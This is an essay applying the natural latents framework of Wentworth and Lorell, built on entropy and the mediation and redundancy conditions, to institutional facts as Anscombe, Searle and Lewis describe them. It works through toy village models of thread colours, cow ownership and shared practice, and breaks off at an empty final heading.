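# Are money, property, promises and consent natural latents of a society?

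## What is a natural latent, and what is an institutional fact?

A natural latent is a hidden variable that an observer can infer from any one of several parts of the world and that accounts for everything those parts have in common. The temperature of a gas is the usual example. An institutional fact is a fact that holds only because a community has a practice of counting certain things as something further, as when a printed note counts as money. The first idea comes from probability theory and the second from the philosophy of society, but they seem to fit together well. If Ann owns a cow, her ownership shows in who milks it, the bill of sale, and whom the neighbours ask before they borrow it. These separate traces agree, as one would expect if ownership were a natural latent. Money, promises and consent leave similar traces.

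It matters whether ownership is a natural latent because natural latents come with a guarantee about translation between minds. If it is one, then under certain assumptions any other mind that predicts the same traces already has, in some form, the information about who owns what. Otherwise, a mind might predict a village perfectly well without containing anything that corresponds to "owner".

### Two models of the same observations

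In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. The two models assign the same probabilities to what both agents can observe, but they may explain those observations with different latents, which are variables that nobody observes directly. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out that two theories can agree on every testable prediction and still have radically different internal structures. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's could in principle work out the value of hers. The agents they have in mind are humans and AI systems, people from different cultures, and scientists on either side of a change of theory.

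Their answer uses entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. For a variable Λ that takes the value λ with probability p(λ), the entropy in bits is

H(Λ) = −Σ p(λ) log₂ p(λ).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 99 times in 100 has about 0.08 bits, and a coin with two heads has none. The conditional entropy H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ that remains, on average, after learning X. When it is zero, X determines Λ.

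Suppose now that the observations fall into parts X₁, …, Xₙ, such as regions of space or moments in time. The first condition on a latent is mediation. A latent mediates between the parts if they are independent of one another once its value is known:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × … × P(Xₙ | Λ).

Repeated rolls of a die of unknown bias illustrate this. For someone who does not know the bias, a run of sixes makes another six more likely, but only because it is evidence that the die favors sixes. Someone who already knows the bias cannot predict the next roll any better by looking at the earlier ones.

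The second condition is redundancy. A latent is redundant over the parts if each part alone is enough to determine it, exactly or nearly:

H(Λ | Xᵢ) ≤ ε for every i,

where ε is some small number of bits, and zero in the exact case. Wentworth and Lorell's example is a photograph of a bicycle cut into small patches. Any one patch gives away the colour of the bicycle.

A natural latent meets both conditions over the same parts. One example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container, where the parts are chunks of gas that are far apart and each contain a great many molecules. Temperature is redundant because measuring any one chunk gives a very precise estimate of it, and the estimates from different chunks are almost the same. Temperature also mediates, because once it is known, the exact positions and speeds of the molecules in one chunk don't help predict those in a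 distant chunk. The chaotic motion of the gas has scrambled whatever else the chunks might have shared.

A latent must contain enough information to mediate, but not so much that it stops being redundant. The coarser variable "is the gas above freezing?" is redundant, because every chunk reveals the answer, but it does not mediate. Someone who knows only that the gas is above freezing will still take a reading of 40 degrees in one chunk as strong evidence of 40 degrees in the next. A complete list of the molecules in the first chunk does mediate between that chunk and a second one, trivially, because the list leaves nothing about the first chunk unknown. But the list is not redundant, because no one could recover it from the second chunk.

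Often no variable satisfies both conditions. For two parts, an exact natural latent exists only if some feature computed from X₁ always equals some feature computed from X₂, and the two parts are independent given the value of that feature. In most cases of interest, this is true only approximately. A variable is also a natural latent only relative to a particular choice of parts. A single roll reveals very little about a die's bias, but either half of a thousand rolls gives nearly the same estimate of it, so Wentworth and Lorell prefer to treat the bias as a natural latent over two batches of 500.

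### Why two natural latents must agree

The central theorem is that if a latent Λ mediates between the parts, and another latent Λ′ is redundant over the same parts, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell call this "Mediator Determines Redund", where "redund" means a redundant variable.

With two parts, X₁ and X₂, mediation means that they share information only through Λ, and redundancy means that each contains all of Λ′. Λ′ is therefore shared information, so intuitively Λ must contain it. We can prove this in the exact case by fixing the value of Λ. X₁ and X₂ are then independent, so anything computed from X₁ is independent of anything computed from X₂. But Λ′ can be computed from either, so it is independent of itself. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so fixing Λ also fixes Λ′.

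The theorem also survives small errors, without which it would be of little use outside textbooks. Let ε_med be the dependence, in bits, that remains between the two parts when Λ is known, and let ε_red be the largest uncertainty about Λ′ that remains when one part is known. Then

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which is whichever of heads and tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The first median is nearly redundant because the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all of it from the rare coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about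 the first median. Using a separate error for each batch lowers this bound to 0.058 bits. The general bound gets worse as the number of parts grows, which is another reason to group many small observations into a few large ones.

Suppose Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same parts. Alice's mediates and Bob's is redundant, so hers determines his. By the same reasoning, his determines hers. The two latents therefore carry the same information and can differ only in their labels, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

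If Bob's latent mediates but is not natural, Alice's natural latent is still a function of his, though his may contain much more. Only a natural latent guarantees this for every mediating latent Bob might choose. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, since X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. For Alice's latent to be a function of his in both cases, X₁ alone must determine it and so must X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

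The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- Alice and Bob agree on predictions. They must assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂ taken together, though they may disagree about anything else in the world.
- They agree on how to divide what they observe into parts.
- In each model, the latents mediate between those parts, so that no dependence between them goes unexplained.

The first assumption is delicate because real agents never agree exactly. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post in the same line of work, examines the case where two agents' predictions are only approximately the same. As its title indicates, natural latents are not robust in that case. The fact that small errors in mediation and redundancy are tolerable therefore doesn't mean that small errors in agreement are.

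The definition above is strict: it requires each part to determine the latent. Wentworth and Lorell had earlier worked with a looser, "stochastic" kind of natural latent, which covers more cases but supports a weaker guarantee. They thought they had proved that wherever the stochastic kind approximately exists, the strict kind does too. The online version of *Natural Latents* reports that the proof had a fatal flaw and that the problem is open.

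If all the assumptions hold, the theorem establishes that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists, but not which function it is. This is less than the word "translation" suggests. Wentworth and Lorell say that Alice and Bob would still have to do the hard work of finding out which words go with which latents. If Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent, he has Alice's concept only in the sense that someone could compute it from X₁, which Bob may never do.

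### Facts that need an institution behind them

Philosophers study money, property and similar things in social ontology, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018) describes as the study of the nature and properties of the social world. The entry distinguishes what sets up a social category from what it takes to belong to that category once it exists, and much of what follows depends on this distinction. For example, the question of what makes money exist at all is different from the question of what makes a particular piece of paper money.

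*On Brute Facts* (Anscombe 1958) remains one of the best introductions to institutional facts. Anscombe imagines a customer who has ordered potatoes from a grocer, who has delivered them and sent a bill. Following Hume, the customer accepts these facts but denies that they imply he owes anything. Anscombe argues that the debt consists in no further fact beyond the order, the delivery and the bill. She agrees that these facts amount to a debt only in the context of our institutions, but she holds that the statement "I owe the grocer" does not describe those institutions. They are the background it needs in order to be that kind of statement. Similarly, someone who reports giving a person a shilling is not describing the country's currency.

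The statement therefore depends on a background that it does not mention, and even that background does not settle every case. If the order, the delivery and the bill were all part of an amateur film, there was no sale and there is no debt, even if the customer later eats the potatoes because the grocer does not care what happens to them. Anscombe denies that anyone could list all such exceptions in advance, since for every special context one can imagine a further one that changes how the case should be described. Not every odd circumstance is an exception, however. A customer who loses all his goods and goes to prison cannot pay, but he still owes the money. People who live with the institution tell these cases apart easily, and ordinarily they have no reason to look for exceptions. In the vocabulary of latents, a delivery by itself determines a debt only to within some ε, which depends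 on how often exceptions like the film occur in the neighbourhood.

In Anscombe's "On Brute Facts", a fact is brute only relative to another fact. The fact that someone carted potatoes to a customer's house and left them there is brute relative to the fact that he supplied them. The fact that he supplied them is brute relative to the customer's debt, and the debt is brute relative to the fact that the customer is solvent. Some of the more basic facts also depend on institutions, since a piece of paper is a bill only where people buy and sell.

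John Searle developed the contrast into a general theory and distinguished the two sides more sharply. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (Searle 1995), brute facts are those that need no human institution to exist, such as the fact that there is snow near the summit of Everest, while institutional facts do need one. For example, it is an objective fact, not a matter of taste or opinion, that a piece of paper in Searle's pocket is a five-dollar bill, but it is a fact only by human agreement.

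Searle explains such facts by constitutive rules, which make an activity possible. People are not playing chess unless they follow at least most of its rules. Regulative rules, by contrast, govern an activity that could go on without them; people could drive before there was a rule to keep to the right. Constitutive rules typically have the form "X counts as Y in context C", where X is something one can identify without mentioning the status, Y is the status, and C is the setting in which the rule holds. For example, bills that the Bureau of Engraving and Printing issues (X) count as money (Y) in the United States (C).

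In *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle concedes that the formula looks too slight to support a civilisation, but replies that it can be applied to its own results. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering certain sentences counts as making a promise, making certain promises counts as entering a contract, and entering certain contracts counts as getting married. The Y of each step becomes the X of the next. Statuses also connect across institutions. One person's salary, for example, involves an employer, a bank, a currency and a tax authority, each of which has its own status under further rules.

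He also admits cases that do not fit. A group may treat Sally as its boss, and wait for her before deciding anything, without any prior rule about who counts as a boss. When people found a corporation, there is no existing object to which they give a new status. Most money is like this too. A bank balance has no coins or notes set aside in the customer's name; the bank keeps a record, and a payment changes that record. In both cases a status exists and people act on it, but there is no X.

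Searle insists that he means rules, not conventions. It is a rule of chess that checkmate wins, he says, but a convention that the king is taller than a pawn, since that could as well have been otherwise. (The philosopher David Lewis defined "convention" more exactly, in terms of what people expect of one another.) Others doubt that constitutive rules are a separate kind of rule. Hindriks and Guala, in *Institutions, rules, and equilibria*, argue that they are regulative rules with some new terms added. Searle objects, in *Status functions and institutional facts*, that such theories leave out the rights and duties that come with a status. Both sides accept the "counts as" pattern as a description of how people in a community get from a sign to a status, which is enough for the comparison with natural latents. We can call the common rules and habits that make this connection the community's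 shared practice.

### A banknote seen from outside

A shopper buys bread with a ten-euro note. The shopkeeper accepts it, the next customer takes it as change, a thief finds it worth stealing, and a bank clerk adds ten euros to a balance. Each of them treats the note as money on a separate occasion. Someone who grew up among them could learn from any one of these episodes that the note is money, which looks very much like redundancy.

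But in a single episode, someone who lacks the practice sees only paper going one way and bread the other. The customer might be paying, exchanging gifts, or acting in Anscombe's film, all with the same movements. Searle holds that a description of people's overt behaviour "misses the underlying structures that make the behavior possible". If he is right, a complete record of who handed what to whom would still omit what the participants know. Reading a temperature off a box of molecules also takes some background knowledge, but the physics is the same for every gas, so an observer who has learned it from one container can apply it to the next. What a strip of printed paper counts as depends on the people who handle it, and may be different across the border.

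Everybody's conduct therefore shows the banknote's status, but only to those who know what the conduct means. Does each part of that conduct determine the status by itself, as redundancy requires, or only together with a practice that the observer must already know?

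## Does a status meet the two conditions without the shared practice?

A status does not meet the two conditions without the shared practice. Someone who lacks the practice may learn nothing about a status even from observing the conduct of the whole community. A small example shows why, and by how much each condition fails.

Nobody seems to have published a test of institutional concepts against the two conditions. Computer scientists have formal models of institutional facts, but these models start from the rules, so they don't address whether anyone could recover a status without them. For example, *Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on norms that regulate other norms, treats an institution as consisting largely of "counts as" rules, which define its concepts, and norms about those concepts. People who work on natural latents come closer with an informal argument that laws must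 be part of any natural latent over a population, because police, courts and citizens agree on what the laws are. That argument relies on redundancy and does not address mediation. The derivation below is new and applies the theorem of Wentworth and Lorell to institutional facts as Anscombe and Searle describe them.

### One cow and two possible owners

A cow belongs either to Ann or to Ben. Every household in their village ties a white or black thread to its gate to show whose cow it is. In some villages white means Ann and black means Ben, and in others the colours are reversed.

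| | Ann owns the cow (S = 0) | Ben owns the cow (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| White means Ann (K = 0) | every thread is white | every thread is black |
| White means Ben (K = 1) | every thread is black | every thread is white |

S is the status, and K is the shared practice. If we write 0 for a white thread and 1 for a black one, the thread on gate i is

Xᵢ = S XOR K,

where XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 when its two inputs are equal and 1 when they differ. Ann and Ben are equally likely to own the cow. For an outside observer, who does not presuppose the practice, the two values of K are also equally likely, and K is independent of S.

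Treating K as a coin toss assumes that nothing about white thread makes it a better sign for Ann than for Ben. Many real practices are arbitrary in this way. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) lists five regularities that a theory of norms should explain. One is that norms are "largely arbitrary in content", meaning that different societies have distinct and often opposing standards that work equally well. The paper takes this from earlier research and does not measure it. "Largely" also allows exceptions, so the case where the odds on K are uneven is worth checking later.

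A villager who knows that white means Ann can tell from a white thread on any gate that Ann owns the cow, so H(S | Xᵢ, K = 0) = 0 for every household, and redundancy holds exactly. Mediation holds too, because once she knows that Ann is the owner, she knows that every thread is white, and looking at one gate cannot improve her prediction about the next. Both conditions also hold in a village where white means Ben, with the colours exchanged.

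The villager may never have thought about K. According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, people follow norms mostly by habit and intuition, and they often enforce them consistently while struggling to give reasons for their judgments. The villager can therefore use K to interpret a gate without her model representing K as something she could be wrong about.

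### The same threads without the practice

A traveller who does not know K now sees a white thread. Two of the four cases in the table remain possible: either Ann owns the cow and white means Ann, or Ben owns it and white means Ben. They are equally likely, so

H(S | Xᵢ) = 1 bit,

which is exactly as uncertain as the traveller was before she looked. S fails redundancy by a full bit, the largest possible failure for a fact with only two possible values. Visiting more gates does not help, because all the threads have the same colour and she could have predicted the rest after seeing one. Cryptographers use the same arithmetic in the one-time pad, which combines a message with a random key by XOR. Anyone who intercepts the result without the key learns nothing about the message.

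To test mediation, suppose that someone tells the traveller that Ann owns the cow, but not which colour means Ann. She cannot predict the first thread. Once she has seen it, she can predict the second with certainty. Write I(X₁; X₂ | S) for the number of bits that one thread reveals about another to someone who knows S. Then

I(X₁; X₂ | S) = H(X₁ | S) − H(X₁ | X₂, S) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

S therefore also fails mediation by one bit. The owner does not fully explain why the threads agree, because their agreement also depends on K. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in mediation by comparing the actual distribution with one in which the parts are independent given the latent. Given S, n independent threads would have n bits of entropy in total, but the actual threads have only 1 bit, since one thread fixes the others. The error is therefore n − 1 bits, which grows with the number of households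 and reaches 49 bits in a village of 50.

Adding K to the latent gives exact mediation but does not fix redundancy. The pair (S, K) mediates exactly because it determines every thread. But it has four equally likely values, or 2 bits of entropy, and a thread narrows them only to two. H(S, K | Xᵢ) is therefore 1 bit, the same redundancy error as for S alone.

The colour of the threads, S XOR K, does satisfy both conditions. Any one gate reveals the colour, and someone who knows the colour can learn nothing more from the gates.

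| Latent | Doubt about the latent after seeing one thread | Dependence between two threads, given the latent | Natural latent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, for someone who knows K | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |
| Owner, for someone who does not | 1 bit | 1 bit | No |
| Owner and practice together, K unknown | 1 bit | 0 bits | No |
| Colour of the threads, K unknown | 0 bits | 0 bits | Yes |

No latent that is natural for the traveller can contain the owner. She can compute a redundant latent from a single thread, and a thread is independent of S, so anything she computes from it is too. She can predict every gate in the village without having any variable that tells her who owns the cow.

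She would probably not invent one either. Wentworth and Lorell point out that a natural latent is both the smallest variable that mediates and the largest that is redundant. They therefore expect that minds with limited memory, or that cannot depend on any single input, will often end up using natural latents. They present this as an intuition, not a theorem. If it is right, a traveller who can remember only one bit will remember "white", not "Ann".

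The informal argument about laws has the same gap. Agreement among police and courts makes their conduct redundant, but an observer can infer the law from that conduct only if she knows how to interpret it.

### How much a partly known practice costs

The example is extreme because K hides the owner completely. If the traveller has instead visited neighbouring villages and is 90% sure that white means Ann, a white thread leaves her with 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the owner. If she is 99% sure, it leaves 0.08 bits. The dependence between two threads, given the owner, falls to the same values.

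There is a general limit of this kind. Suppose that S meets the conditions to within ε_red and ε_med for people who know K, whichever value K has. Then for someone who does not know K, and any two parts,

H(S | Xᵢ) ≤ ε_red + H(K)

I(X₁; X₂ | S) ≤ ε_med + H(K).

The first line holds because one can find the owner by learning the practice and then reading the thread, so doubt about the owner cannot exceed doubt about the practice plus any doubt an insider would still have. The second line holds because learning K can remove at most H(K) bits of dependence between the threads. In the cow example with even odds, both errors reach this limit.

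The failure is therefore a matter of degree. Someone who moves to a country with nearly the same property rules loses very little information about who owns what, while someone who knows nothing about the practice may lose all of it. An observer's uncertainty about a status can't exceed the status's original entropy.

### Natural given the practice

Ownership is a natural latent for the villagers but not for the traveller. We can call such a status *natural given the practice*, because it meets both conditions for anyone who holds K fixed but may fail them for someone who does not know K.

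To see what the theorem gives the villagers, take the probabilities that hold when K has a particular value k and apply "Mediator Determines Redund" to those. The proof works for any probability distribution, so it works for this one. Let S and T be two latents that are both natural over the same two parts, given K = k. Then

H(S | T, K = k) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red,

and the same bound holds with S and T exchanged. When the errors are zero, S is unique up to relabelling within that community. One villager may think of the animal as Ann's cow and another as the cow that Ben may not sell, but each could work out what the other believes.

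The colour of the threads is also a natural latent given K = k, so within each village it is just a relabelling of the owner. In some villages white means Ann, and in others the labels are swapped and white means Ben. A traveller who doesn't know K therefore doesn't know which function from colour to owner to use.

This happens even though the guarantee about translation holds. The villager and the traveller make the same predictions, since each expects the threads to be all white or all black with equal probability. They divide the village into the same gates, and the latent mediates in each model. The theorem therefore guarantees that the villager's latent is a function of the traveller's. But the traveller still doesn't know whom to pay for the cow, because she can't match either of her variable's two values to a person, even though they are the right values.

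The guarantee no longer applies when the odds on the owner are uneven. Suppose Ann owns the cow with probability 0.7, and white means Ann. A villager who knows what the colours mean expects white threads with probability 0.7. The traveller still expects them with probability 0.5, because K is as likely to reverse the colours as not, so their predictions now differ. The traveller still learns nothing about the owner from seeing a thread. If she knows the odds on Ann, her uncertainty is 0.88 bits both before and after she sees it.

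The traveller learns more from a herd. Suppose the village has 100 cows, each equally likely to be Ann's or Ben's independently of the others, and every gate has a thread for each cow, coloured by the same rule. She can then use the threads to sort the cows into two groups by owner. This gives her 99 of the 100 bits needed to list the owners. She still doesn't know which group is Ann's and which is Ben's, and she needs to know that to buy a cow.

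That result depends on one rule covering the whole herd. If the meaning of the colours varied independently from cow to cow, an observer could learn nothing about ownership from the threads. Real practices fall between these two cases. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* describes norms as highly dependent on the situation, people's roles, the place and the culture. An observer who has to work out separately what a sign means in each setting is missing far more than one bit.

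The colour would predict the threads equally well, but the villagers keep track of the owner, partly because their rules are about owners. *Governing Governance* explains that "counts as" rules build up a set of abstract concepts, which people can then use to state norms concisely. "Only the owner may sell the cow" is one short rule that works in every village and would still work if the colours changed. Without the concept of an owner, the rule would have to list what each colour permits to whom in each village. The traveller doesn't need such a rule to predict threads. If she also watched who milks the cow and who sells it, she might learn K, which is a question about the practice itself.

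### Villagers who forget

So far every household has displayed the right colour. Suppose now that each household, independently of the others, ties the wrong thread 5% of the time. For someone who knows that white means Ann, one white thread leaves a 5% chance that the cow is Ben's, and the doubt is

−0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.286 bits.

Mediation still holds exactly because the mistakes are independent, so someone who knows the owner learns nothing about one household's mistakes from another's. Redundancy holds only roughly, since more than a quarter of the original bit of uncertainty remains.

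Asking several households quickly reduces the doubt. The majority answer is wrong about once in 138 cases with three households, about once in 860 with five, and less than once in ten billion with 25. These figures assume that households make mistakes independently, so they would not hold if a rumour reached every household.

Grouping observations tightens the bounds because a group leaves less doubt about the owner than a single household does. If the two parts are single households, each leaves 0.286 bits of doubt, and the theorem allows two natural latents to differ by up to twice that, or about 0.57 bits, which is more than half of all there is to know about the owner. If the two parts are groups of 25 households, each leaves less than two billionths of a bit, and the bound falls to less than four billionths.

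The bound for single households is loose because more than one variable can roughly qualify as a natural latent. The colour on the first gate, treated as a latent over the first two gates, mediates trivially, and the second gate leaves only 0.45 bits of uncertainty about it, so it is a rough natural latent too. But it is one household's opinion about who owns the cow, which is wrong in 5% of cases. Over two large groups, the corresponding latent is the majority colour in the first group, which almost never differs from the colour that stands for the real owner.

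Grouping doesn't help the traveller who lacks K, who still has 1 bit of uncertainty about the owner however many gates she visits. It also makes mediation worse for her. Given the owner, two forgetful households share about 0.55 bits through the unknown practice, because their mistakes reduce the agreement between them, while two groups of 25 share almost a full bit.

### How many people have to know?

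The forgetful village shows the difference between two versions of redundancy. The strong version, used so far, requires each part alone to determine the latent. Earlier work on natural latents used a weaker version, described in *calculating natural latents via resampling*, which requires that leaving out any one part loses almost no information about the latent. For people who know K, ownership in a village of 50 forgetful households fails the strong condition by 0.286 bits but easily passes the weak one, since leaving out one household makes almost no difference.

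The traveller, however, learns nothing about the owner from either 49 threads or all 50. Because removing a thread loses her no information, the owner passes weak redundancy perfectly. It still isn't a natural latent for her, because it fails mediation. But anyone who wants to use weak redundancy as evidence that a community's conduct reveals a status should require the remaining parts to determine the status, not merely to give as much information about it as all the parts together.

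Wentworth has remarked in an online discussion that neither condition is right for most everyday concepts. The strong one is too demanding, because nobody can recognise a dog from a single atom. The weak one is too lenient, because one could remove far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. He would like a condition in between, such as requiring that most random samples of 2% of the atoms be enough. The simple version of this fails because one can use XOR to encode information so that any 2% of the parts reveal it while any smaller set reveals nothing. This encoding requires individual parts that hold an enormous amount of information, so he suggests that limiting their size might make the condition work. He said that he and his colleagues were still working on the problem.

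For ownership, a condition on groups seems right. A thread holds only one bit, so nobody could use that trick to hide the owner, and someone who knows the practice could identify the owner from almost any 25 households. An exception would be a group of 25 newcomers who have not yet heard whose cow it is. The kind of source matters as well as the number, since one bill of sale may settle what a dozen neighbours only half remember. How nearly an actual status meets the redundancy condition therefore depends on how many people or records an insider would need to consult, and which ones would be enough.

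## Is the shared practice itself a natural latent?

The shared practice is approximately a natural latent, but over different parts of the village from those that reveal a cow's owner. Someone who knows the practice can tell from any gate who owns the cow. To learn the practice, an observer needs a person's history of what they have seen with several cows. One such history is nearly enough, because people who share a practice have reasons to keep their habits consistent with one another's.

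### Why one person's habits reveal everyone's

David Lewis explained these reasons in *Convention* (1969) with an example from Oberlin, Ohio, where local telephone calls used to cut off without warning after three minutes. If both people rang back, both got a busy signal, and if both waited, nobody called. Residents settled into the habit of having the original caller ring back while the other person waited.

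Lewis calls a regularity of this kind a convention if it meets several conditions. Almost everyone follows it and expects almost everyone else to. People have a common interest in coordinating, so each wants to follow the regularity, and wants others to, provided that most people do. Another regularity, such as having the person who received the call ring back, would have served as well, and people would have preferred it if most others had followed it. Finally, these facts are common knowledge. Roughly, everyone has reason to believe them, everyone has reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe them, and so on.

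The thread colours fit Lewis's analysis well. Ann and Ben may both want the cow, but neither minds which colour stands for whom as long as everyone reads the gates the same way. Ownership fits less well, because Lewis requires people to have roughly the same preferences among the outcomes, and Ann would rather the cow were hers.

Hindriks and Guala's account allows for such conflicts. They describe institutions as rules in equilibrium, meaning that no one can gain by breaking the rules while the others keep them. Suppose two groups of herders want the same pasture, but a fight would cost either group more than the grass is worth. If each group stays on its own side of a river and defends that side, neither gains by crossing. Hindriks and Guala point out that an outside observer can describe such an institution as a regularity in behaviour, while a member thinks of it as a rule about what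 to do.

In an equilibrium, each person's conduct is a good response to everybody else's. A herder who turns his cattle back at the river acts sensibly only if the people on the far bank would drive them off. An observer can therefore infer the herder's expectations from his conduct, and the others' conduct from his expectations, since he would have learned by now if he were wrong. The same inference works for a villager who buys cows from whomever the white threads indicate. If her neighbours used white for the other owner, she would have paid the wrong person and found out.

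### What five cows reveal

We can calculate how much we learn from one villager's history. Suppose each villager remembers five cows, and no two villagers remember the same cow. For each cow, the villager remembers the colour of the thread and whether Ann or Ben milks the cow. The threads are always correct, but the owner does the milking for only 90% of cows, and the other person milks the rest. As before, the odds on the owner and on the practice are even.

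For cow j, let Sⱼ be the owner, Cⱼ the colour of the thread and Mⱼ the milker, with 0 for Ann or white and 1 for Ben or black. Let Eⱼ be 1 if the wrong person does the milking, which happens with probability 0.1. Then

Cⱼ = Sⱼ XOR K

Mⱼ = Sⱼ XOR Eⱼ

Cⱼ XOR Mⱼ = K XOR Eⱼ.

The owner cancels out in the last line. An observer who compares the thread with the milker doesn't need to know whose cow it is. Each cow gives her one vote on the meaning of the colours, and the vote is right 90% of the time. She can then go with the majority of the five votes, which is wrong only if at least three of them are wrong:

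10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086.

She therefore gets the practice wrong in 0.86% of cases. How sure she can be depends on how the votes fall.

| Votes | How often | Chance that the majority is wrong | Doubt about K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 59.0% | 1 in 59,050 | 0.0003 bits |
| 4 to 1 | 32.9% | 1 in 730 | 0.015 bits |
| 3 to 2 | 8.1% | 1 in 10 | 0.469 bits |

Seeing one history leaves an average uncertainty about K of H(K | one history) ≈ 0.043 bits, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from histories that split 3 to 2. Longer histories leave much less uncertainty. In histories with eleven cows, the majority is wrong only about once in 3,400.

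K also mediates exactly between the histories. They cover different cows, so someone who already knows what white means learns nothing about one villager's cows from another's. Two histories share about 0.92 bits, and K accounts for all of it. By Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, any other latent that mediates exactly between two histories leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.043 ≈ 0.09 bits of uncertainty about K. So anyone who predicts the two histories in the same way, using a latent that fully explains the connection between them, has almost all of the information about the practice.

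This also makes it much easier to tell who owns a cow. If the traveller first learns one villager's history and then sees a thread for a new cow, her uncertainty about its owner falls from 1 bit to 0.043 bits.

K is a natural latent for the traveller, or for a child still learning what the colours mean. For a villager who never doubts that white means Ann, K is a constant with zero entropy, so both conditions hold trivially and there is nothing to infer.

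### What the calculation assumes

The calculation assumes the observer already knows that owners usually milk their own cows. If Ann and Ben usually milked each other's cows for hire, she would confidently reach the wrong conclusion about the threads. If she didn't know whether milkers are usually owners, she would learn only which colour goes with which milker. Something in a history has to be connected to ownership in a way she can assume from the start.

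Mediation also depends on villagers remembering different cows. If two of them had noted the thread and the milker of the same cow, their histories would share almost 1.5 bits that K does not explain, namely who owns that cow and whether the owner milks it. Differences in wealth would cause a similar problem. If Ann might own nine-tenths of the herd or only a tenth, a history full of Ann's cows is evidence that the next villager's history will be full of them too, even for someone who knows what white means. To mediate, the latent would have to include Ann's share of the herd, which can be estimated only roughly from five cows. Neighbours who copy each other's mistakes would also break mediation, though an observer can reduce that problem by comparing people who live far apart, as with the chunks of gas.

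Real practices contain many rules. Suppose a practice consists of 20 independent rules, each with two equally likely versions, and each villager has seen five relevant cases for every rule. By the same arithmetic, one villager's history leaves about 0.86 of the original 20 bits unknown (20 × 0.043). But a villager who has never sold land or made a will may have seen no cases for half of the rules, and her history leaves more than 10 bits unknown. Strictly, only the part of a practice that almost everyone uses is a natural latent over individuals. The rest may still be a natural latent over larger groups, provided each group includes someone who has dealt with land and wills.

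Even for a single rule, the match is never exact. An exact natural latent requires an informative feature of one history that is certain to equal a feature of another. No such feature exists here, because any cow may have the wrong milker, which makes every combination of votes possible under either practice. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) gives a simple example of how suddenly an exact match can fail. Two people each hold a copy of the same random bit, but 1% of the time a fresh coin toss replaces one copy. The information that both can extract with certainty drops from 1 bit to zero, although the copies still have 0.955 bits of mutual information. A real practice can therefore be only an approximate natural latent, and whether it counts as one depends on the size of the errors.

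The errors are smaller for yes-or-no rules than for customs that are matters of degree. *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) measures redundancy error by how much a second observation adds about the latent after the first. For two observations with a joint bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, this error approaches half a bit for the best exact mediator as the observations become more alike, and it falls to zero only when they are identical. For example, if Alice and Bob each roll a die of unknown bias many times, adding Bob's rolls doubles Alice's sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit more information however many times they roll.

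A village might have a custom like this for the share of milk a hired herdsman keeps, with each bargain varying a little around the customary figure. A second villager's records would always improve the estimate of that figure by about half a bit. A second history of five cows adds only 0.040 bits about the meaning of the threads, and the gain shrinks towards zero as the histories get longer. The same post includes the conjecture that this difference is part of why language and the genetic code use discrete symbols, which suggests, though only as a conjecture, that who owns a cow is a better candidate for a natural latent than what counts as a fair share.

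### Copied lines and magnets

Even an arbitrary fact, such as the choice of colours, can meet both conditions if something has copied it.

In a standard illustration, one artist draws random purple and green lines and sends a second artist a copy of only the green ones. The second artist then adds her own random purple lines. Anyone can recover the green lines from either picture, and once they are known, the rest of one picture doesn't help predict the other. The green lines are therefore an exact natural latent, although the first artist could have put them anywhere.

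The meaning of white thread is an arbitrary choice that parents taught to children and buyers picked up from sellers, so the same choice now appears in everyone's history. An observer who wanted to remove it would have to get people to tie different threads, rather than just describe the village differently.

The drawings also depend on background knowledge. Someone who looks at only one picture can't tell that the second artist was allowed to add purple lines but no green ones. The green lines are a natural latent for people who know that rule, just as the owner is for people who know K. Even when the green lines are a natural latent, whether their position is useful information depends on how widely people copy them. If a whole school of artists used the same lines and mostly sold to shopkeepers, the lines on someone's wall would be evidence of their trade.

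The Ising model, a simplified model from physics, shows how an arbitrary choice can become common to a whole system without anyone sending it to each part. Tiny magnets sit on a large grid, and each points up or down and tends to line up with its neighbours. If this tendency is weak, magnets that are far apart are independent, so there is nothing for a latent to explain. If it is strong enough, most of the grid settles in one direction. Which direction is arbitrary, but once the grid has settled, any large enough patch shows it, and distant patches are nearly independent given it, so the consensus direction is a natural latent.

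The wish to match one's neighbours plays the same role in the village as alignment does in the grid, although magnets have no expectations and so don't have conventions in Lewis's sense. The comparison helps to separate two kinds of change. If white comes to mean Ben instead of Ann, K has a new value but is still the variable to look for. If the pull between neighbours in the grid weakens far enough, a phase change leaves no consensus direction, and this alters which variables are natural latents. The village would go through a similar change if people stopped caring whether their threads matched, or replaced threads with a written register, and K would then no longer explain anything.

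### How many people it takes to change a practice

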